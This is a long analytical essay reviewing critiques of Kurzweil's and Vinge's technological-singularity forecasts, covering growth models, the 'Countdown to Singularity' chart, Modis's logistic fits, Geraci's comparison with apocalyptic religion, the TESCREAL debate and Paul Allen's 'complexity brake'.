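Ten years later, Nordmann asked how people who make such claims "have gotten away with it". In the IEEE Spectrum essay *Singular Simplicity*, he blamed the way scientists work together. Experts are quick to challenge an extraordinary claim in their own field, but research on complicated systems now needs people from many fields, who must often take one another's word and who all hope the combined project will succeed. A chemist on a nanobot project might trust the neuroscientist to know what the devices should do in the brain, while the neuroscientist trusts the chemist to be able to make them, so nobody has much reason to question the whole project. Nordmann's account explains how the burden of proof (not his phrase) could pass to outsiders, who must then show that the project can't work. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no case of a scientist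 who kept quiet for this reason.

Nordmann's example of careless extrapolation is more convincing. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. But two measurements can support very different forecasts. A straight line through them gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while a constant percentage rate gives about 180,000. Both calculations leave out the tiring concentration needed to send each bit, which he considers the real limit. This argument is about dates, and it counts against Vinge's range as well as Kurzweil's, since both men relied on hardware trends.

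Nordmann also doubted that progress was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of computers. Readers responded with long lists of later inventions, and one made the better point that a history of acceleration would only be supporting evidence. Nordmann hardly discusses the more important question of whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself.

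Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, find in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Vinge was surer in 1983 that the singularity would come than of how it would come. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". In 1993 he added the argument that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini call this belief that transformation is certain "strong transformationalism". They contrast it with Bostrom's more modest view that superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and it proves technically possible. They argue that Kurzweil goes further than Vinge by extending his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and calling the singularity our "destiny".

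Their reading is slightly unfair to Vinge. In the 1993 essay, he does call the singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but he also writes that "maybe it won't happen at all". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he described it as "not at all a sure thing". His considered view seems to be that competition will lead people to build superhuman minds if such minds are possible.

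Uncertainty about the process does not make the result more certain, though in 1993 and 2010 Vinge took the number of possible routes as grounds for confidence. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same thing, the chance is still 30 percent. Vinge wrote that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, so having several routes probably raises the chance of success much less than their number suggests.

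Fisher and Severini conclude that people who call the transformation certain need strong arguments. They also warn that the belief can reinforce itself, since a company or government that considers superhuman AI inevitable has a strong motive to build it first. The forecast might then come true partly because people believed it, even though their original reasons were poor.

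## Kurzweil's chart of accelerating change (2005)

Kurzweil's own reasons for his forecast are a short mathematical model and a set of charts. The model appears in his 2001 essay and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. It starts from two assumptions. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. And W grows at a rate proportional to that computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones. Together they mean that knowledge grows in proportion to itself:

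dW/dt = cW, so W = W₀eᶜᵗ

Here W₀ is the starting level, t is time and c is a constant. W grows exponentially and is finite at every date.

The result is very different if knowledge grows in proportion to its own square:

dW/dt = cW², so W = W₀/(1 − cW₀t)

As t approaches 1/(cW₀), the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and W goes to infinity. If W starts at 1 and c is 0.1, both formulas begin with growth of 10 percent a year. The exponential reaches about 2.5 after nine years and 2.7 after ten, while the squared formula reaches 10 after nine years and is infinite after ten.

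The squared formula describes hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) quotes Yudkowsky's argument for this kind of growth. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. If AIs take over the research and think faster on each new generation of hardware, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity.

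Kurzweil considers the squared formula in his appendix but rejects it because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy. He instead adds exponentially growing spending on computers to the model and claims "double exponential" growth, whose percentage rate itself rises exponentially. This growth eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity. In the 2001 essay, he reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

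The difference between exponential growth and a true singularity matters for Kurzweil's dates, though the AI researcher Walsh (2016) calls it a "quibble" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. A hyperbolic formula becomes infinite at a particular date. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so anyone who relies on it has to choose a date on other grounds.

The result also depends heavily on the word "proportional". If discoveries got harder to make, the growth rate might be proportional only to the square root of W. Starting again from 1 and growing at first by 10 percent a year, knowledge would then reach 36 after a century, compared with about 22,000 under exponential growth. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But he assumes the proportionality without measuring it, and the rising difficulty of research, which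 Paul Allen later cited against him, would make growth slower than the model predicts.

### A knee that moves

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and becomes explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". A blog post from that September, *singularity is near* (2005), objected that exponential curves have no knee. If something doubles every year, a ten-year graph of it looks flat until about year seven and then shoots up. On a twenty-year graph of the same size, year ten is only a thousandth of the way up the page, and the bend seems to come at about year seventeen.

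Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found Wired magazine, turned this into a general objection in 2006. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that an exponential curve looks the same from every date. Anyone looking back along the curve sees a flat past and a nearly vertical present, and concludes that something enormous is about to happen. People could have drawn the same graph when the first cities appeared, and will still be able to in 3006. Kelly calls the singularity "a traveling mirage". Like Gibson, he expects life to feel ordinary throughout.

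Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed about the mathematics and answered with the history of the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, following a curve of the same shape, and that growth changed how people lived.

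That is a good answer to the claim that an exponential can't bring a real change at a particular time. The difference was the size of the network relative to the world's population, which hardly changed in those ten years. But the curve doesn't determine where such a threshold lies, so Kurzweil has to defend it separately. The billionfold threshold behind 2045 rests on his judgement, and Kelly is right that the steepness of the graph doesn't show how close it is.

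### The countdown

The chart that drew the most criticism is "Countdown to Singularity", on page 17 of the 2005 book. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity* on Kurzweil's website, the horizontal axis gives how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis gives how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by the same amount. The events run from early life through stone tools, the wheel and printing to the personal computer, and fall close to a straight line. A companion chart plots fifteen separate lists of milestones in the same way, and most of those points lie near a similar line.

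Three entries from one of the fifteen lists show what the line means. The first mammals appeared 200 million years ago, and the next milestone came 135 million years later. Agriculture appeared 10,000 years ago, and the next milestone came 5,000 years later. For modern physics, the figures are 100 and 50 years. In these cases, the wait for the next event is between a half and about two thirds of the event's age. Across the whole list, it ranges from about a sixth to nine tenths, but most waits are between roughly a half and three quarters.

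This has a consequence that Kurzweil doesn't seem to have intended. If the wait for the next event is always half the event's age, events come twice as fast each time the distance to the present halves, and infinitely fast at the present. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects in his own appendix, and the rate becomes infinite on the date from which the chart's maker counted back. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* argues that his diagrams would have been much easier to understand if he had plotted the number of events per year, which is one divided by the wait. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov plotted a similar series that way.

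When the book came out, the blogger Kevin Drum thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) he accused Kurzweil of cheating by ending the chart about thirty years before the present. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kelly reprinted the extended chart and imagined Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, drawing his own version in 1800. Franklin, too, would have found that the singularity was about to happen.

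Kurzweil replied to both men that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a scale of years before the present can't show future dates. He said he had meant the chart to show only that change sped up in the past. He is right about the scale, but this means that the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" can't help date the singularity, and the forecast has to rest on charts with an ordinary time axis. He pointed Drum to one such chart, which shows how long each new communication technology, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use.

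### Who chose the milestones?

Even as a record of the past, the chart may owe its straight line to the way people make lists. Ten made-up events could be dated 10 billion years ago, 1 billion, 100 million, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps between them would be 9 billion years, 900 million, 90 million, and so on down to 90 years. Each gap is nine tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points would form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though the dates came from a spacing rule and not from history.

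Real compilers do something similar without meaning to. They know the last few centuries in detail and the remote past in outline, so a list of twenty milestones will probably have several from the last thousand years and a handful from the first billion. The axes exaggerate the effect, because the time from one event to the next can't be longer than the first event's age. The chart could still have come out differently, since events spaced evenly through time would give a level line. Hutter, who credits the point to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, calls Kurzweil a master of such plots and warns readers to be wary of how he selected the data.

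The biologist P. Z. Myers objected on his blog to the chart's biological milestones, which include the arrival of mammals, primates and humans. He wrote that a biologist could find similar branchings in the ancestry of cows. The first few billion years of the chart follow human ancestors, and the line would look much the same for cows, which never invented anything and were not heading for a singularity.

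Another blog post, *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009), asks why the chart has stone tools and personal computers but no aircraft, nuclear weapons or Moon landing. Adding these twentieth-century events would shorten the most recent gaps between events and make the acceleration look stronger, so the omissions don't favour Kurzweil. They do suggest that he had no fixed rule for choosing events. The post's other example is a steam engine built in the ancient world, which people ignored because labour was cheap. This is more awkward for Kurzweil, because a chart of successful steps has no place for an invention that led nowhere for some sixteen centuries.

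Kurzweil uses the companion chart to answer the charge that he cherry-picked events. Its fifteen lists come from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He argues that these lists show the same acceleration, so his own choice of events can't have produced it.

This clears him of picking events to suit his theory. But compilers who share a bias towards the recent past would also agree with one another. The lists also contain less about technology than their number suggests. Eight of the fifteen include no event from the last thousand years except the present itself, mostly because the compilers were interested in fossils or stars, and two of the remaining seven are by the same man. The lists disagree about dates more than the chart suggests. The museum's list puts the invention of writing 6,300 years ago, and another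 puts it 40,000 years ago. That gap takes up less than a tenth of the width of the chart, whose axes run from the Big Bang to the present.

Measuring backwards from today also hides a long slowdown. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the universe's development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang. The first particles formed within a fraction of a second and the first atoms within a few hundred thousand years, while stars and galaxies took far longer. When dates are counted back from today, the first particles and atoms are practically the same age as the Big Bang, and one of the fifteen lists puts the Big Bang, quarks, protons and atoms in a single entry.

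### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, compiled that list. He made two of the fifteen and supplied exact dates for several others, but he disagrees with the conclusion Kurzweil drew from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis used thirteen sets of milestones. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that he treated every milestone as equally important and calculated the complexity each one added by dividing its importance by the time to the next. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results.

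A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose something starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. In year 5 the exponential is at 32 and the logistic at 31. In year 10 they are at 1,024 and 506, and in year 15 at 32,768 and 970. Someone with only the first five years of measurements, each with an error of a few percent, could not tell which curve they came from.

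Milestone dates are much less exact than that, so they seem unlikely to settle the matter. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* accepts that the same series could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis chose the logistic because of the quality of the fit and, in his words, "common sense". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that his curve implies that complexity was growing fastest in about 1990.

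Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues more generally that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He suggests that Kurzweil's "knee" might be the point where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential. In that case, only about one more factor of ten of growth remains. The example above is consistent with this, since in year 7 the logistic has reached 114 against the exponential's 128, and its ceiling is about nine times higher. Unlike an exponential, an S-curve does have such a point, but people can recognize it with confidence only after growth has slowed.

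Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that could be proved wrong. Twenty years after the first paper, he published an update under the same title. He reported that the exponential fit had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he could see none. The logistic fit put the next milestone at about 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

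Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, about as important as the internet, and expects the next in 2050–2052. By his own count, then, both fits were wrong. The exponential predicted three milestones by 2018, but he had found only one by 2025. The logistic predicted that one for 2033, at least eight years too late. A supporter of Kurzweil could also dispute the count by nominating the iPhone of 2007 or the gene-editing method that biologists developed in 2012, and Modis has no neutral rule for excluding them.

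The peak has moved as well. The 2002 paper put it at about 1990, and the 2025 paper put it "around our times." Modis (2026) writes that the complexity of society may be at a historical peak now. The later papers model complexity itself instead of its growth, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. But like the knee, the peak keeps appearing close to the year of publication, so it invites the same suspicion.

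### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. In his 2001 essay he argues that when one technology approaches its ceiling, engineers switch to another with a higher ceiling, so overall growth remains exponential. His evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines that span five successive technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the early American censuses, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Fisher and Severini describe his picture as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last.

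S-curves add up to an exponential only if their heights and timing are right. If each new technology raises the ceiling a thousandfold and a new one takes over every ten years, the total roughly doubles every year. If the changeovers come every twenty years, it doubles every two years. If each technology adds the same amount, with ceilings of 1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000, the total follows a straight line. Kurzweil's claim is therefore an observation about computing, based on four changeovers, and doesn't guarantee a fifth. He also expects a final ceiling, set by the limits of matter and energy, though not in this century. He and Modis agree that growth must level off but disagree by a century or more about when.

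Computing prices since 2001 are the obvious test of this. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on flat chips, would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. He was right that something would take over, but most of the gains for AI have come from graphics processors, silicon chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once.

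The double-exponential formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay implies a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2000 and about eleven months by 2025, but his 2024 book gives sixteen months. If the figures are comparable, computing has kept growing exponentially, but the growth has not sped up as the formula requires.

Two graphics cards give a rough check. Nvidia sold its 8800 GTX for $599 in late 2006 and launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the newer card does about 140 times as many calculations per dollar by Nvidia's ratings for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every two and a half years. The newer card can also do much less precise 4-bit arithmetic, which is good enough for running many AI models. Counting those calculations at their advertised peak shortens the doubling time to about eighteen months, close to Kurzweil's current figure. The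 4-bit count is arguably fairer, since his forecasts for the years after 2000 assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use. But two cards from one company are weak evidence, and Nvidia may have charged more in 2025 because AI had made its chips so popular.

Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023. He put that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 dollars, the RTX 5090 offered about a seventh of that per $1,000 when counting 4-bit operations, and about a two-hundredth when counting 32-bit operations. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy the power of a brain in about 2028 by the first count or 2035 by the second. A delay of five or twelve years is not a serious failure for a forecast made in 2001. However, gains from lowering precision are limited, because engineers have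 already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve the number only twice more before they reach a single bit.

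## Robert Geraci on the singularity as apocalyptic religion (2008)

While critics of the chart asked whether Kurzweil's evidence supports his forecast, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, asked where the hope for the future Kurzweil predicts comes from. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci compared popular books about robots and artificial intelligence with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He published a book with the same main title in 2010. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he also looked at how far the idea had spread.

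The ancient texts include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra. In Geraci's account, their writers believed that God would soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. God would then set up a perfect kingdom and give people glorified bodies so they could live there forever. They saw all this as part of a divine plan that nothing could stop.

The main modern authors Geraci discusses are Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University who described uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). Geraci argues that they promise the same things as the ancient writers but expect evolution and technology to bring them about. He doesn't accuse them of secretly believing in God, and he notes that nearly all such authors reject the idea.

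### Four features, ancient and modern

Geraci (2008) identifies three features of apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in it. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) quotes the definition from Geraci's book, which adds a dualistic view of the world.

The ancient writers divided the world into good and evil, and history into a dying age and a new one. In Moravec and Kurzweil, Geraci finds a division between the mind, which they value, and the body, which holds it back. Their alienation follows from this division, since people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Moravec wrote that the worst aspect of personal death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

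The new world is cyberspace, where uploaded minds will live alongside far more intelligent machines. From there, intelligence will spread through the universe. Moravec expected the advancing robots to leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". He and Kurzweil both think this will start soon and consider it inevitable. Kurzweil bases this on his law of accelerating returns, and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis has suggested that the laws of physics may lead to supremely intelligent machines.

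As for purified bodies, Kurzweil and Moravec expect uploaded minds to live first in robots and later without them. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail, which Geraci compares to the resurrection.

Kurzweil's own statements support part of Geraci's reading. He called his work a "spiritual quest" in 1999, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that "we need a new religion". He explained that religion has mainly served to rationalize death, because until recently people could do little else about it. He added that the new religion has no God yet but will have one once intelligence has filled the universe and woken it up. Geraci credits authors like Kurzweil with "intellectual honesty" and complains that most commentators overlook it.

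### Where the comparison is weak

The division between mind and body is the least convincing of the four parallels. Good and evil are not much like mind and body, and Geraci can match them only by using "dualism" for both. Christians also traditionally expect the dead to get their bodies back. Cole-Turner quotes the Catholic catechism's teaching that people will rise "with their own bodies", and he notes that most biblical scholars consider a sharp split between soul and body foreign to the Bible. Horváth (2026) describes transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, as "technognostic". The word refers to the gnostics, ancient believers who hoped to free the spirit from the material world and who may be a closer match for Moravec than Paul is.

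Kurzweil's future also has no God to bring it about. In Cole-Turner's summary, the Christian God exists from the beginning and draws the universe to its appointed end, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only late in the process and is partly a product of it. A Christian who trusts God's promise therefore has no reason to expect it to fail, but Kurzweil has less reason for confidence because he relies on a trend, and trends sometimes fail.

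Kurzweil also does not describe a last judgement, since nobody in his future suffers for having doubted him. Moravec comes closer, writing that an entity which fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may happen to people who stay too long on Earth. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) calls this damnation "for the late adopters". But the damned in Revelation are punished for wickedness, not for falling behind.

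Hughes writes that most believers in the singularity expect the technology to arrive whatever people do, much as most believers in end-times prophecy expect it to be fulfilled. They dismiss wars, bans and energy crises as unlikely to stop the technology, and Kurzweil insists that his trends continued through past wars and depressions. Believers often point out that God alone brings about the rapture, while people have to build the singularity. That takes a great deal of human effort, but on this view it hardly matters what any particular person or government decides.

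Geraci's evidence also fits uploading much better than it fits the merger. He treats the British engineer Kevin Warwick as an exception, because Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Kurzweil's merger begins the same way, and in a 2005 interview with Cory Doctorow, Kurzweil said the singularity would be "gradual, smooth".

Doctorow observed in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that the singularity comes with rules for living, a resemblance to religion that is missing from Geraci's list. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman had written a book on how to stay healthy long enough to benefit from later technology, and Doctorow compared this to keeping oneself pure for the rapture. He never decided whether the singularity was a technical belief or a spiritual one.

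The closest parallel may be the timing. Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* taught millions of Americans about the rapture. Lindsey took a saying of Jesus to mean that the generation that saw certain signs would also see the end. He thought the chief sign was the founding of Israel in 1948, counted a generation as about forty years, and concluded that the end could come by about 1988. Kurzweil and Lindsey both believe that the universe will change within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

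Nothing of the kind happened in 1988. Cole-Turner adds that the first Christians expected all the dead to rise within a few decades. When that didn't happen, their successors revised the timetable and kept the faith. He leaves open whether believers in the singularity will have to do the same.

### What "rapture" is supposed to prove

People who call the singularity a rapture could mean that the idea descends from Christianity, that it satisfies the same needs as religion, or that it is false. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

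Geraci's best evidence that the singularity idea descends from apocalyptic religion is a contrast with Japan. Followers of Shinto, a religion native to Japan, find sacred power in made objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often held ceremonies for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", though he has also said that nobody can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci concludes that the Western hope of escaping into machines is only one way of combining robots with religion.

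This is suggestive, but two cultures differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci says scholars need much more data. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds. The connection is visible only in hindsight, when it is easy to find a precursor for almost any idea.

Hughes, himself a transhumanist, traces a longer line of descent. In 1626 Francis Bacon imagined an island where scientists worked to prolong life and restore youth. In the eighteenth century Benjamin Franklin and the French philosopher Condorcet thought reason might one day conquer death. Hughes thinks these men took up religious hopes and proposed to fulfil them through science. But he also traces liberalism, social democracy and Marxism to Enlightenment thought. If descent from Christian hope discredited the singularity, it would count against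 them too.

He also gives examples that Christian influence can't explain. The Epic of Gilgamesh, which is older than the Bible, tells of a king who sets out to find immortality and fails. A Buddhist text promises a future kingdom without war in which people live for 80,000 years. If people in such different places wanted the same things, the resemblance between Kurzweil and Revelation may come from a shared wish rather than borrowing.

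Geraci calls transhumanism a religious movement, relying on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to "the superhuman and the subhuman". That definition might also cover a book comparing people with apes and computers. It is easier to believe that the singularity meets some of the same needs as religion, since it offers life after death and a purpose for the universe. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, Hughes found that more than nine in ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. This shows how they see themselves, but a belief can comfort people who don't call it religious.

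Even if both claims are right, the forecast could still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists thought this sounded too much like the Book of Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint radiation left over from the early universe, which is strong evidence for what people now call the Big Bang. Geraci never says the singularity won't happen. He writes that its promises matter to the public "whether or not they are plausible".

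However, the religious appeal of a forecast should affect how much weight people give the forecaster's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people alive today will be able to live forever. A forecaster with nothing at stake might predict this 80 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. That prediction should raise the reader's estimate to about 47 percent. A forecaster who badly wanted to live forever might predict it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false, so the same prediction should raise the estimate only to about 12 percent.

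Wishful thinking can make Kurzweil's confidence nearly worthless as evidence for the singularity, but it can't make the singularity less likely than it seemed before we considered his confidence. The strength of the evidence in his charts doesn't depend on his hopes.

The number of intelligent believers is also weak evidence for the singularity, because an idea that promises eternal life would attract people even if it were poorly supported. More than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in 2009 on the campus of a NASA research centre. In a survey that Geraci promoted on robotics websites, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI.

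Geraci cares most about this public influence. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. That is a lot to credit them with, since nanotechnology also had supporters with ordinary commercial and military interests. But he sensibly recommends that religious hopes be open to public debate if they influence where public money goes.

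### Fear of death, money and other motives

Glenn Zorpette, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum editorial about the rapture of the geeks, attributed belief in the singularity to the fear of death. But he acknowledged that some versions of the singularity promise no eternal life, and his explanation doesn't cover the people who believe in those, including people who expect superintelligent machines and dread them. He also asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil and answered "because we all know it's wrong", which is a weak argument.

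John Horgan, a science journalist who wrote for the same issue, was harsher two years later. In *Singularity Schtick*, a post on his Scientific American blog, he called the singularity a "cult" and noted that Kurzweil hoped to resurrect his own father. The New York Times had implied that people should take the singularity seriously because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan answered this appeal to authority fairly by saying that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made neither resurrection nor reincarnation any more credible.

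Horgan was less careful about Kurzweil's motives. When they debated in 2008, Kurzweil had struck him as "all too sincere", but by 2010 Horgan suspected that he might be repeating the idea to sell books, lectures and health supplements. Nothing Kurzweil did could count against this explanation, because Horgan could attribute his claims to faith if he was sincere and to money if he wasn't. Horgan's better argument was that brain research kept uncovering new complexity, which he thought Kurzweil had badly underestimated.

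Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that the living can never verify either the rapture or the singularity. This is doubtful even for the rapture, because the people left behind would presumably notice that others had disappeared. It is wrong about most of Kurzweil's forecast, since anyone alive in 2029 can see whether a machine passes the Turing test. Lanier's point does apply to uploading, because a copy would say that the transfer had worked whether or not the original person had survived it.

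Kurzweil had already answered the charge that his views were religious in *The Singularity Is Near*. The technology writer George Gilder had described them as a substitute for people who had lost their faith. Kurzweil agreed that there were at least apparent similarities, but said he had studied trends to time his inventions, not to find another religion. According to Hughes, the book includes a joke picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet announcing the end.

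The practical origin of Kurzweil's graphs lends them some credibility, because it suggests that he drew the first ones before he had a grand hope to protect. But an inventor who misjudges the market three years ahead loses money and learns from the mistake, while a forecast for 2045 can't be corrected in a similar way until the date is close. By 2005, Kurzweil had also written openly about how much he wanted to live to see that date.

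Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, describes the biases that have long accompanied the belief that history is about to end in paradise or disaster. Such beliefs can lead people to overestimate or underestimate dangers, or to decide that nothing they do will matter. He applies this to both optimists and people who fear superintelligence. Yudkowsky's institute wanted to build a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from dangerous ones, and Hughes calls this plan magical thinking. He thinks people who know about these biases can correct for them and then judge the risks on the evidence.

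### TESCREAL and its critics

By 2024, critics were using the comparison with religion against much of the AI industry. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts from Geraci's thesis and finds people still promising that technology will fix a broken world and bodies that must die.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* calls transhumanism the backbone of the group and treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The article grants that Microsoft and Google want profits,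 but argues that the race to build human-level AI also depends on these beliefs.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper traces the values behind this race to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity through selective breeding. This is another argument from descent, with much the same limits as Geraci's. Hughes had already answered a version of it in 2012, pointing out that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom, whereas he associated eugenics with forced sterilization and murder. The history may still be a useful warning about who decides what counts as an improvement.

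Torres also calls TESCREAL a "secular religion" whose followers want to build heaven in this world, and asks what such people would refuse to do if they thought paradise depended on it. Geraci hardly discusses this worry in his papers, but it is serious because political movements that promised a perfect society have excused terrible crimes.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan also found that the conduct Torres objects to was mostly fundraising, work with governments and advice on talking to journalists, which every social movement does. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, committed an enormous fraud, but Brennan notes that other effective altruists condemned it. This is a reasonable answer about past behaviour, but it is less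 reassuring about what people might do if they believed superintelligence was only months away.

Brennan's other objection is that the label lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone and wants to halt research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will cost lives. Brennan agrees that the label can help outsiders notice the assumptions these people do share, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan argues that the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is over whether AI could destroy humanity within a few decades, a factual question that calling either side religious doesn't help to answer.

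The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that the space colonies and endless life that technology billionaires promise amount to a form of salvation, and that the science behind them is poor. Religion News Service quotes a later article in which he writes that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. He may be right that both groups make AI companies look important, but predictions of disaster could benefit those companies and still be correct.

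## Paul Allen against Kurzweil on the complexity of the brain (2011)

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan, published a scientific objection to Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that the brain is too hard to understand for it to happen by 2045. Allen had paid for a good deal of brain research himself and had founded an institute for it in Seattle in 2003. Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later.

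### The complexity brake

In the extracts that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, Allen and Greaves begin with software, pointing out that a faster computer only runs today's programs faster. They believe a singularity also requires much smarter programs, which nobody can write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition. Scientists, they write, are "just scraping the surface of this".

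Kurzweil's schedule therefore requires brain science to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of that. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their description of discovery as irregular, with years of slow laboratory work between unpredictable flashes of insight and an occasional new theory that makes researchers reconsider what they thought they had settled.

Allen and Greaves also argued that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake". A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all, but they argued that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling thinks that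 cancer research and macroeconomics have run into the same problem. One of his readers replied that a new theory sometimes makes things simpler, as Newton's did.

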